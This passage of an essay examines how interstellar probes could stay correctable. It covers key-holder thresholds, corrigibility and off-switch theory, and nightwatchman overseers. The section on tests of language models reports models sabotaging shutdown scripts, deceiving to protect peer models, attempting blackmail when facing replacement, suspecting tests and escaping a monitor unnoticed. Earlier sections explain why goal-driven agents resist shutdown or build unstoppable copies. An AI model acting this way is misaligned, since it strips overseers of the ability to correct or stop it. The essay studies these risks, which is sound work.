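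In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic caused a correlated failure. The holders live in different parts of the world to reduce risk, but now they could not easily travel to the same room, according to *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* by ICANN, which oversees IANA's work. At the end of March, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching its normal quorum. A lock had also caused the first delay to a ceremony in ten years, because a locksmith needed two working days to drill it out (The Register, 2020).

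Kühne reports that IANA revised its rules and four holders handed their credentials to its staff. Three credentials are enough to activate the key, so IANA staff temporarily held enough to activate it, which the rules had previously prevented. The holders followed the April ceremony online, and anyone could watch the livestream. The emergency plan worked, but only by suspending the separation that the threshold was supposed to guarantee. A probe's key holders would also need an emergency plan, and an attacker might find it easier to defeat than the ordinary rules.

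The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, so they would not need another ceremony that year. Home could sign a probe's renewals in advance for the same reason, but it would have to guard the unsent renewals as carefully as keys.

### Heirs, rivals and conquerors

Keyholders eventually retire or die and have to be replaced. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held one of the 21 root-key positions since 2010. Only four of the original holders remain, and the positions have changed hands 19 times. At that rate, a panel of nine would need about 500 handovers in 1,000 years, each with some risk that a key share is lost or given to the wrong person.

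The right to control a key can pass to someone else without the key being moved. According to the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010), ICANN originally provided the root-key service on behalf of the US Department of Commerce. IANA's operator now works under a contract from ICANN. The four remaining original holders have served under both arrangements, and a computer that checks their signatures cannot detect which one is in force.

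The old root key also signs its replacement, as in the key lists described earlier. Computers can accept the new key after observing it for some time, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA published the latest key in January 2025 and switched to it on October 11, 2026. ICANN received reports that the switch had affected some systems despite 21 months' notice, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). IANA plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

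A probe could identify the rightful successors at home by accepting whoever the last panel named. This gives it a clear answer even when people at home disagree, but the answer may be wrong, because the last panel might have named its successors under threat or without any right to choose them.

A government can cease to exist during even a short interstellar mission. The Soviet Union was one of three governments entrusted with the treaty documents under Article XIV of the Outer Space Treaty, and it dissolved almost 25 years after signing. A probe traveling at 0.2c would take about that long to reach Proxima and report back. Russia took over the Soviet role because other states accepted it as the successor. A probe can't observe that acceptance, so an already trusted source has to report it to the probe.

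If home splits into rival states, requiring signatures from more than half of the key holders prevents more than one state from commanding the probe. With nine holders and a threshold of five, a five-to-four split leaves only the larger side able to issue commands, as long as nobody signs for both. If the holders divide into three groups of three, nobody can command the probe until two groups agree. That may be frustrating, but it is better than sending a self-replicating probe contradictory orders for decades.

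A conqueror who captures five holders can sign anything the panel could. Home could make capture harder by spreading the holders across countries and, eventually, planets. It could also give each holder a second key whose signature looks normal but makes the probe pause. This defense would fail if the conqueror had a copy of the probe's software, which would show which key was which. The second key would also let a single dishonest holder pause the probe.

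Even a peaceful home civilization has to decide whether later generations may overrule the people who launched the probe. The launchers chose the mission and paid for it, but their descendants will probably know more about the target and will have to live with the consequences. Launchers who wanted a correctable probe also presumably expected someone to learn something after they were gone. Descendants should therefore be able to overrule them in most cases.

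The exception is a restriction that protects others, such as a ban on settling inhabited systems or a limit on copying. Later governments might be less careful than the launchers, and the inhabitants of the target system would have no vote. Probes could therefore accept later orders that tighten these restrictions but reject orders that loosen them, as with the copying limit described earlier.

### Fewer signatures for stopping

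Home could require agreement from three of the nine holders to stop a probe and from seven to change its goals. With the figures above, home would have a 54 percent chance of losing the power to change the probe's goals, but only a 0.4 percent chance of losing the power to stop it. Corrupt holders would have a 5.3 percent chance of being able to stop the probe wrongly, which is tolerable if the probe pauses with its receiver on.

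Stop orders from rival groups also don't conflict, so if two groups of three each order a probe to stop, it can obey both. But if three signatures were enough to change its goals, one group could send it to a planet and another could tell it to stay away.

The drawback is that any three holders could stop the probe whenever they liked. They could also block any change to its goals by refusing to sign, since the six others would be too few to approve it. They might use this power to extract concessions from the rest of the panel. A pause during braking could also send the probe past its target for good, so an order to interrupt braking should need at least five signatures.

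One compromise is to let three holders issue a stop order that lapses unless five confirm it. If the panel needs a year to decide and the probe is coasting at 0.2c, the confirmation arrives 15 months after the original order does, so the pause would have to last at least that long. Home would also have to limit how often the same three people could order another pause.

Letting a pause expire automatically would work well for a flyby probe, which loses little if a pause during the cruise ends this way. For a self-replicating probe, an order to stop copying should stay in force until at least five holders lift it. Otherwise, if a disaster prevented the panel from meeting, the order would expire and copying would restart.

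## Whether an intelligent probe would obey

A genuine order can still fail if the probe's own program rejects it. A simple probe has a fixed list of responses, so it carries out any command that passes its checks unless something breaks. Because help is years away, builders may instead give a probe a goal and leave it to work out the steps. Such a probe could treat a stop order as an obstacle to that goal. Nearly all the theory on this problem comes from research on AI systems in general, and nobody has tested it on an interstellar probe.

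### Why a goal is a reason to resist

Suppose a probe ranks its plans by how many planets it expects to survey. It expects to survey ten if it carries on and none if it obeys a stop order. Unless its goal also gives weight to obedience, ignoring the order ranks higher, even if the probe has no fear of death or instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" from Stuart Russell, a co-author, to make the same point.

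The probe would have the same reason to resist corrections. If people at home decide that only planets with signs of life matter, the probe will judge that change by its old goal, under which surveying fewer planets is a mistake. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that this is true even if the machine knows its makers meant to give it a different goal. It would then have a reason to deceive them about the difference.

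*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument, in which an agent can enter either of two rooms, where it still has further moves, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Because shutdown closes off every other option, agents with most goals will tend to avoid it. This tendency would make them a threat to humanity only if they had to disempower people to avoid being shut down. A probe several light-years away could avoid shutdown without overpowering anyone, by ignoring the message.

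### What a corrigible probe would have to do

Soares and colleagues say that a corrigible agent must do at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

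A probe that let its receiver fail would break the third condition without refusing an order. The fourth condition covers the copies that a self-replicating probe makes.

Soares and colleagues study the problem mathematically by considering an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's goal should make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and let it build only successors that also obey. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal task. They found no design that met all five requirements.

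The simplest design gives the probe a fixed reward for shutting down when ordered. Suppose the probe expects 10 points from finishing its mission. If shutting down after a stop order earns 2 points, the probe has a reason to keep the order from arriving. If it earns 20, the probe has a reason to provoke the order, perhaps by behaving dangerously. Only a reward of about 10 would avoid both problems, and it would have to be adjusted whenever the number of points the probe expects from its mission changes.

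### Compensating a probe for shutdown

*Utility indifference*, a method from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. The agent's total score is

U = N if no stop order arrives, and U = S + f if one does

where N is the score for the normal mission, S is the score for shutting down properly, and f is a correction that makes the two cases equally good on average:

f = (expected N without an order) − (expected S with an order)

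If the mission is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, then f adds 8 to the value of shutdown, and the probe expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when ordered to and won't give up anything of value just to make the order more or less likely.

But the probe also won't give up any mission value to keep its successors obedient. Suppose adding a stop circuit to a copy takes factory time and lowers the value of the mission from 10 to 9.9. Without the circuit, nobody could stop the copy, and the shutdown score would fall from 2 to −1,000. The correction makes up the difference between the mission and shutdown scores, so it would rise from 7.9 to 1,010, and the probe would expect 9.9 points with the circuit and 10 without it. It would therefore leave the circuit out, however dangerous an unstoppable copy might be. For the same reason, it would not spend power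 on a receiver used only for stop orders.

A second flaw is that the agent plans as if the order will never come. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin that is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button after tails, it values this plan at 10, because it assumes the button won't be pressed and so counts only heads. Similarly, a probe might arrange to report a false fault if its target turned out to be barren, so that home would recall it.

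*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that partly fixes this. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of simulated worlds and that agents have an incentive to protect its key parts. The proof only covers worlds without hostile forces strong enough to break the layer, so it does not apply to a probe that someone might capture.

### A probe that is unsure of its goal

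Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a machine that tries to do what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. In their off-switch game, a robot has a plan worth U to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off.

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The person approves good plans and stops bad ones, so the value of waiting is the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. For example, suppose the robot thinks U has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and waiting is worth 0.70.

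The robot's reason to wait comes entirely from its uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 1, the robot gains only 0.002 by waiting. A probe that learned more about what people at home want during its flight could therefore lose almost all its reason to ask, even if some of what it had learned was wrong.

A confident robot also tolerates little human error. If the person gives wrong answers at random, the uncertain robot does better by waiting as long as fewer than 22 percent of the answers are wrong. For the confident robot, the limit is about 0.4 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of human error, that a robot dealing with imperfect people will keep its off switch working only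 if it is uncertain.

Too much uncertainty makes the machine useless, though. A probe at Proxima that asked about everything, one question at a time, would get ten answers in 85 years.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent with almost any goal, but concedes that override can help the agent if it does not treat its goal as settled. The paper calls this the strongest reply to its own argument.

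### Orders that rest on old news

An interstellar probe doesn't meet two assumptions of the off-switch game, that waiting loses nothing and that the person knows what the plan is worth now. When a probe at Proxima asks about a plan, the answer arrives 8.5 years later and reflects the situation when the question left. In the example above, waiting gains 0.2, so a probe should act without asking if it would lose more than that during the wait. A probe doesn't have to wait for a stop order it didn't ask for, but the order may still be out of date.

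To see how much this matters, let U be the plan's value now and V its value when home last observed it. Suppose both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If nothing has changed, ρ is 1. If the old value is no help in predicting the new one, ρ is 0. For now, assume the probe has no fresh information.

If home vetoes every plan that looked negative, deferring to home is worth

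0.346 + 0.352ρ

and acting on the average is worth 0.5. Deferring is better only if ρ is above about 0.44.

Home can do better by allowing for the age of its information. Its best estimate of the plan's current value is 0.5 + ρ(V − 0.5), and it should veto the plan only if that estimate is negative. When ρ is 0.4, for example, this means vetoing only plans with V below −0.75.

| Correlation (ρ) | Home vetoes whatever looked negative | Home allows for its old view |
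|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If people at home account for their information being out of date, a probe never does worse by deferring to them than by acting on its average estimate of a plan's value, because they can always approve the plan when they know too little to object.

The distance at which naive vetoes start to do harm depends on how fast things change. If the correlation halves every 20 years, it falls to 0.44 after 24 years, a signal's round-trip time to a probe 12 light-years away. If it halves every 1,000 years, the corresponding distance is about 600 light-years.

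Some reasons for a recall don't go out of date while the order travels. A design fault that engineers find in the probe's twin at home is still a fault when the order arrives. Engineers should therefore include the reason with each order, so the probe can tell news about its design from guesses about its surroundings.

### When the probe knows more than home

A real probe would have its own instruments, and its data on the target would be years newer than the data at home. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result may fail if the robot can learn about the plan's value from other sources. The robot might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

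*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and a machine that may each have information the other lacks. It assumes that both want the same outcome and that the person is perfectly rational. Under these assumptions, the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows.

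In most cases each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
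|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person approves only on the new system, and the average result is 1. Both do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, even though the person is rational and has the same goal. The average is then 1.75, because the old code does little harm on the wrong system.

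Garber and colleagues show that some obvious ways to make a machine defer more often can have the opposite effect. These include giving the person more information, giving the machine less, and adding a limited communication channel between them. In one of their constructions, a machine that always defers almost never does so once it can send a single extra message.

This is awkward for interstellar missions because every link to a probe is limited and the two sides will always know different things. The probe can see its target, while people at home know what they now want and which faults they have found. They could avoid some of the conflict by sending conditional orders, such as "brake only if you detect no radio signals from the planet". Such orders use the probe's latest observations but let people at home decide how it should respond to them.

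Later work drops some of the game's other simplifications. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to many decisions, and the machine learns to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is low. A probe would have to learn this before launch, since it would get few answers during the flight. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the person knows what they value, and only the machine knows how good its observations are. A probe would be in a similar position if its instruments had aged in ways its operators couldn't measure.

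### When the goal itself is the fault

In Garber and colleagues' model, a well-informed machine can safely ignore a badly informed person because the two share a goal. But people at home may be sending the order precisely because the probe does not share their goal.

The earlier example can include a probe that sees its surroundings perfectly but scores plans by a faulty goal. Let r be the correlation between its scores and the plans' real value to home, and suppose the scores have the same mean and spread as the real values. If the probe carries out every plan with a positive score, the result is worth 0.346 + 0.352r to home. The naive veto has the same formula, so the side with the higher correlation should decide. With ρ at 0.6, home should overrule a probe whose r is 0.3 and leave alone one whose r is 0.9.

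The probe can't make this comparison by checking its own scores, because its plans are always right by its own measure. A faulty probe with excellent instruments could blame every disagreement on outdated information at home, just as a sound probe would. Operators at home shouldn't accept "you are out of date" as a reason for refusing a stop order, even though it will often be true.

Making the probe uncertain about its goal helps only if it resolves the uncertainty in the right way. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that has to learn what satisfies people in order to maximise their inner satisfaction. It might learn that drugs work best, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, a probe that learned its goal from how excited people were by its reports might invent discoveries. Telling it to stop would not help if it treated the instruction only as data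 about excitement.

For a stop order, then, obedience should not depend on the probe's own estimate of whether stopping is a good idea.

### Indifference to a longer life

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that make the difficulty precise. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up other things they value. More patient agents will give up more. This is a particular problem for interstellar probes, which must be patient enough to work for results decades or millennia away.

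Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that prefers one history to another only if both have the same length (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). Suppose a probe could obey a stop order in year 20 or block it and run until year 40. An ordinary agent chooses the option with more surveys. Thornley's agent prefers five surveys in 20 years to two in 20 years, but has no preference between either of these and nine in 40 years.

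Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave like this in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes. The agents collected coins and could step on a button that made the game last longer. They earned less reward for game lengths they had already chosen often, which encouraged them to choose each length equally often. For each length, the researchers measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in that time. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agents came close to the best possible scores for both usefulness and neutrality between lengths.

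*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. It attaches a shutdown instruction to every act and requires the machine's preferences about its task and about shutdown to be independent of each other.

Two difficulties would arise on a probe. First, an agent that doesn't care how long it runs might not avoid a collision that would destroy it. Builders could perhaps deal with this by counting a wrecked probe as one that is still running but achieving nothing. Second, the condition covers only the agent's own lifespan. Given two possible histories in which it runs for 20 years, a probe could still prefer the one in which it builds copies that nobody can stop, if those copies survey more planets.

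### Obedience ranked above the mission

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent maximising a single ordinary reward can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or enter disastrous states that it is mistakenly rewarded for reaching. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate goals in a fixed order of priority.

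| Rank | Goal | What it could mean on a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | Wait for home's decision and follow it |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | Keep the receiver and shutdown circuits working |
| 3 | Truthfulness | Send only true reports |
| 4 | Low impact | Avoid steps that close off other options |
| 5 | The task | Survey the target |

Each goal has a weight, and the weights must be far enough apart that the lower goals combined can't outweigh deference. For example, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 can satisfy the conditions if the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting for a decision scores 10 and acting without one scores −10, a difference of 20 points. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together change the total by at most 19, so acting without a decision scores lower than waiting, however valuable the mission.

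The agent defers because of how its goals are ranked, regardless of what each side knows, which avoids the paradoxes that Garber and colleagues found. But a probe that waited for word from home before every step would get nothing done, so builders would have to limit deference to major steps and to orders that had already arrived.

The exact proof covers a single decision. Nayebi extends it to agents that make many decisions and create other agents. He shows that if the goals are learned with small errors, the chance of breaking a safety condition stays within a bound. The extension gives less weight to later events, so it seems less reassuring for a mission that lasts millions of years.

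Nayebi also shows that a corrigible machine isn't necessarily beneficial. It is beneficial only if people switch it off whenever their information suggests that this would be better. People at home could do this faithfully and still be wrong if their information was a century old.

If an attacker can modify the agent, no general method can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi proves this by showing that such a method could also determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Checks are possible over a limited number of steps, so a probe could need a new one before each major stage of its mission, with no engineer there to perform it.

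Soares and colleagues had already objected to safety goals that work as penalties. They argue that an agent that gains from misleading its makers will look for ways to do it that fall outside the definition of deception, and that building a machine that runs such a search is itself dangerous. They compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread. Nayebi's ranking makes the penalties too large to outweigh, but the agent still has to learn what counts as waiting or lying, which Nayebi accepts is the main remaining problem.

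A probe could also neglect its other goals to serve the top-ranked ones. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources checking it repeatedly. A probe like that could use up its propellant keeping its antenna perfectly aligned with home.

### Passing obedience to copies

A self-replicating probe has to build obedience into each copy, and a disobedient copy will build more disobedient copies, so even a small chance of failure in copying matters. The table assumes that each act of copying carries the same risk, that obedience never returns once lost, and that disobedient probes copy themselves no faster than obedient ones.

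| Chance of a lapse per copy | Obedient after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The galactic exploration that Barlow describes takes about 1,000 generations of probes. Even at the lapse rate in the last row, one per million copies, a recall would be incomplete. If probes settled all of the galaxy's roughly 400 billion stars, about 400,000 copies would lapse, and each would start a line of disobedient probes.

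A recall would favour self-copying probes that did not comply. Obedient probes would stop copying when the order arrived, so every probe built afterwards would descend from one that had ignored the order or never received it. Repeating the order would stop the probes that had missed it, but not those that had refused.

If every copy is identical, a checksum like the one described earlier can catch accidental lapses. Probes that learn are much harder to check, because their programs change in ways that people at home can't approve in advance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary-looking training data can make a language model resist shutdown, so a probe that retrained its copies on local data could accidentally make them disobedient.

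Whether lapses would grow or shrink over the generations is an open question. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-correcting, so that a slightly flawed probe would help repair the flaw in its copies. The opposing worry is that training produces machines that protect whatever goals they already have, in which case a flawed probe would protect the flaw too. *The Veto Variable* finds no result that settles which view is right.

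Copies might also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven AI models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers describe deception and disabled shutdown mechanisms. If a recall travels through a tree of colonies, each colony has to forward an order that will end the work of its own descendants, and it could fail to do so even if it accepts its own shutdown.

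Testing one probe at a time would miss this kind of failure. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that limited tests of single agents do not show that people can correct a whole system of agents. It calls for tests in which agents can create successors and be shut down, so researchers can see whether a shutdown spreads.

### Tests on today's language models

Language models are the closest thing to an intelligent probe that researchers can test. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* follows up an experiment by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The DeepMind team asked its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve a series of maths problems, fetching each with a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that using the command again would shut it down before it could submit its answers.

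The team counted anything except immediately using the command as a failure to comply, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message might come, and to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

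Many of the failures were fairly mild, such as trying to submit the answers early, but in the second version the model sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script. Two OpenAI models, tested in 500 trials each, also complied every time with the clearer instructions. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. DeepMind concludes that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the experiment is poor evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

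A critic in the comments replied that the models had still worked out that shutdown would interfere with their task, and had merely given explicit instructions more weight. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might help achieve a goal. A defender of the study answered that trying to finish an assigned task is enough to explain the results, without a general tendency toward self-preservation.

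For a probe, the cause matters less than the result, since the probe doesn't stop in either case. The experiment does suggest a simple precaution, which is to state before launch that a stop order outranks the mission.

A thousand trials without a failure also provide limited reassurance, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. If that were the chance of a lapse each time a probe copied itself, only 5 percent of probes would still be obedient after 1,000 generations. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

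Other tests have produced more alarming behaviour. Salib, a legal scholar, describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic put 16 leading models into simulations where they faced replacement or shutdown. Essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail or worse in some simulations. The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are better evidence of what models can do under pressure than of how often they would do it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test, which could make the tests more like ordinary use.

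Even realistic tests are much less useful if the machine suspects it is being tested. In the DeepMind experiment, when Gemini had no advance warning and failed, it wondered in a third of cases whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a stronger version of this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment. This doesn't mean that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test. But builders who watched a probe obey in the laboratory couldn't be sure that it would obey four light-years away, where it could be fairly certain that nobody was about to intervene.

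Reading the machine's written reasoning would help, but AISI found that this is becoming less reliable too. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In a weakly protected simulation, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64 percent of all runs, but it escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions. Controllers at home would often have a similarly limited view of a probe, since a slow link has little room for a full record of its reasoning.

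Developers are starting to write rules that give shutdown priority. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A rule like this would resolve the ambiguity DeepMind found, but builders would still have to train a probe to follow it and check that the training had worked.

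The builders could continue the checks after launch by sending practice orders. An order to pause for a day would barely affect a 21-year flight, and if the probe refused, the builders would at least know not to launch more of the same design. However, a probe that obeyed only harmless orders would pass every test, because the practice orders would all be harmless.

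## Correction without a central overseer

Practice orders are useful only while someone at home can send them. Home may disappear during the mission, or the probe may be so far away that orders arrive centuries out of date. Forethought, a research organisation, cites a historical comparison by Kevin Kohler in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to Proxima takes about 17 times as long.

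A probe too far from home to get help from there stays correctable only if something closer can detect and fix its faults. Builders could send a *local overseer*, a system that travels with the probe and enforces rules. They could also have neighbouring probes check one another, write a code that includes rules for amending it, or build a probe that corrects itself by reasoning.

### Why the safeguards would have to leave with the probe

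In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues for a ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern what follows. Stone worries that one settled star system could destroy all the others. The worst case is vacuum decay, in which a violent enough experiment tips a small region of space into a more stable state. The change then spreads at the speed of light and tears all matter apart. There would be no warning, and nobody would be left to punish those responsible.

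Even a tiny risk per star system adds up. If N systems each have a chance p of causing such a disaster in any century, the chance that at least one does so within T centuries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵀ

If the chance is one in a trillion per century for each of 100 billion systems, the probability that it happens in at least one of them is about 10 percent in the first century, 63 percent over 1,000 years and more than 99.99 percent over 10,000 years.

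Stone later discussed possible defences in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026). The percentages in the table are Stone's guesses from 2025.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Debris fields around settled systems, to destroy fast craft |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | Equipment that detects and repels it |
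| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | None, except perhaps fleeing at nearly the speed of light |

Stone's argument depends heavily on unresolved physics. If vacuum decay is impossible, p is zero for that danger, however many systems people settle. In 2026 Stone put the chance that any threat of this kind is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day". The formula also assumes that star systems behave independently. If they all ran the same program, they would behave in roughly the same way, and the overall chance of disaster would be close to either 0 or 1.

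Stone writes that preventing every such disaster would require a system of government that spreads with the settlers or ahead of them and that nobody can overthrow or evade. It would need to know every route to catastrophe, observe anyone who might be following one, and be able to stop them. It would also have to deal with any aliens it met. Stone remarks that some of these conditions basically describe God, and suggests that people might need to build a superintelligence before they settle other stars.

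The safeguards would have to be in place before launch because a colony that leaves without an overseer can refuse one later. Stone accepts that an early, slow mission might not be the point of no return, since a faster ship could catch up and invite the settlers to join. Forethought also exempts very slow probes and those that can't copy themselves, but it warns that a rogue colony might outrun or overpower an overseer sent after it.

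One reply to Stone is that AI monitors could travel on the probes, so the government would not have to rely on messages from home. Stone suggests this too, but it weakens the case for a ban only once someone can build a trustworthy monitor. Another reply is that colonies could defend themselves against some of the dangers. In 2025 Stone expected attackers to have the advantage in the long run, but by 2026 leaned towards thinking defenders would. If defenders do have the advantage, a well-run colony would be safer from a bad neighbour, but the bad colony would be harder to correct because it could also defend itself against home.

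### A nightwatchman on every probe

The most developed proposal for a local overseer began as a passing suggestion in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 in which humanity delays superintelligent AI until 2040. The supplement, which covers the government of space, suggests protecting property rights there by having every probe sent to settle another star system carry a "nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The nightwatchman would stop the colony from launching probes to seize others' resources.

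The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which protects people's rights and enforces contracts but does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had already proposed such an AI as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

Forethought worked the suggestion out in more detail in August 2026. Its nightwatchmen would enforce a universal code with three main rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. The scheme works like this:

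1. Every probe leaving the solar system carries a nightwatchman. Launches may have to wait until people have agreed on its design and rules.
2. At the destination, the nightwatchman keeps a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to defeat anyone else in the colony. It may need to monitor the growth of industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
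3. It lets a probe leave the system only with a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. It also blocks launches that break rules against wasteful racing.
4. It prevents anyone in the colony from breaking the code, which probably means auditing how they use computers and other resources.
5. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities.

The nightwatchman could also enforce voluntary contracts, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some resources as the other wishes. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his promise for 2 million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check on Andy from the start.

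The main advantage for recall is that the overseer is already at the factory when an order to stop copying arrives from home, so it can enforce the order even if the probe's own program does not follow it. If no order arrives, the overseer still prevents launches that break the code.

The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. If each of our galaxy's roughly 400 billion stars had a nightwatchman, each nightwatchman could have at most a 1 in 400 billion chance of ever failing just to bring the expected number down to one. Engineers would need more than a trillion flawless trials to demonstrate that. Forethought hopes instead for backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, although the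 proof can't show that the specification is right.

Updates would be slow. Forethought gives two examples of what might prompt one, a vote to add a new prohibition and the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. A vote among settlements up to 1,000 light-years from home would take at least 2,000 years, since the ballots have to come in and the result has to go out. A vote across the whole galaxy would take about 150,000 years. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will stop receiving messages from the centre. Forethought doesn't expect to need updates about new dangers, because it thinks people will probably have discovered most of the relevant science before they leave the solar system.

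The nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off, after people have settled every star system they can reach. Ideally, they would wait until the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of contact, so that a disaster in one could not spread to the others. Toby Ord estimates that this would take about 150 billion years for our group of galaxies, more than ten times the present age of the universe. Forethought replies that the vast majority of lives might come after that. It concedes that switching off would leave nothing to prevent mass suffering.

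### Objections from its own authors

Forethought lists several drawbacks, starting with lock-in. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress. If it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will find ways around it or rewrite it for their own ends. Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after careful reflection. It also argues that the alternatives, such as a single wise AI making all the important decisions in each star system, would lock in more.

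Another danger is that a single bug could affect every colony at once if all the nightwatchmen were identical, and no colony would be strong enough to resist. Using different designs would reduce that danger but raise the chance that at least one was flawed, and a single rogue system might be enough to destroy everything within its reach. Forethought accepts this as a trade-off between diversity and security.

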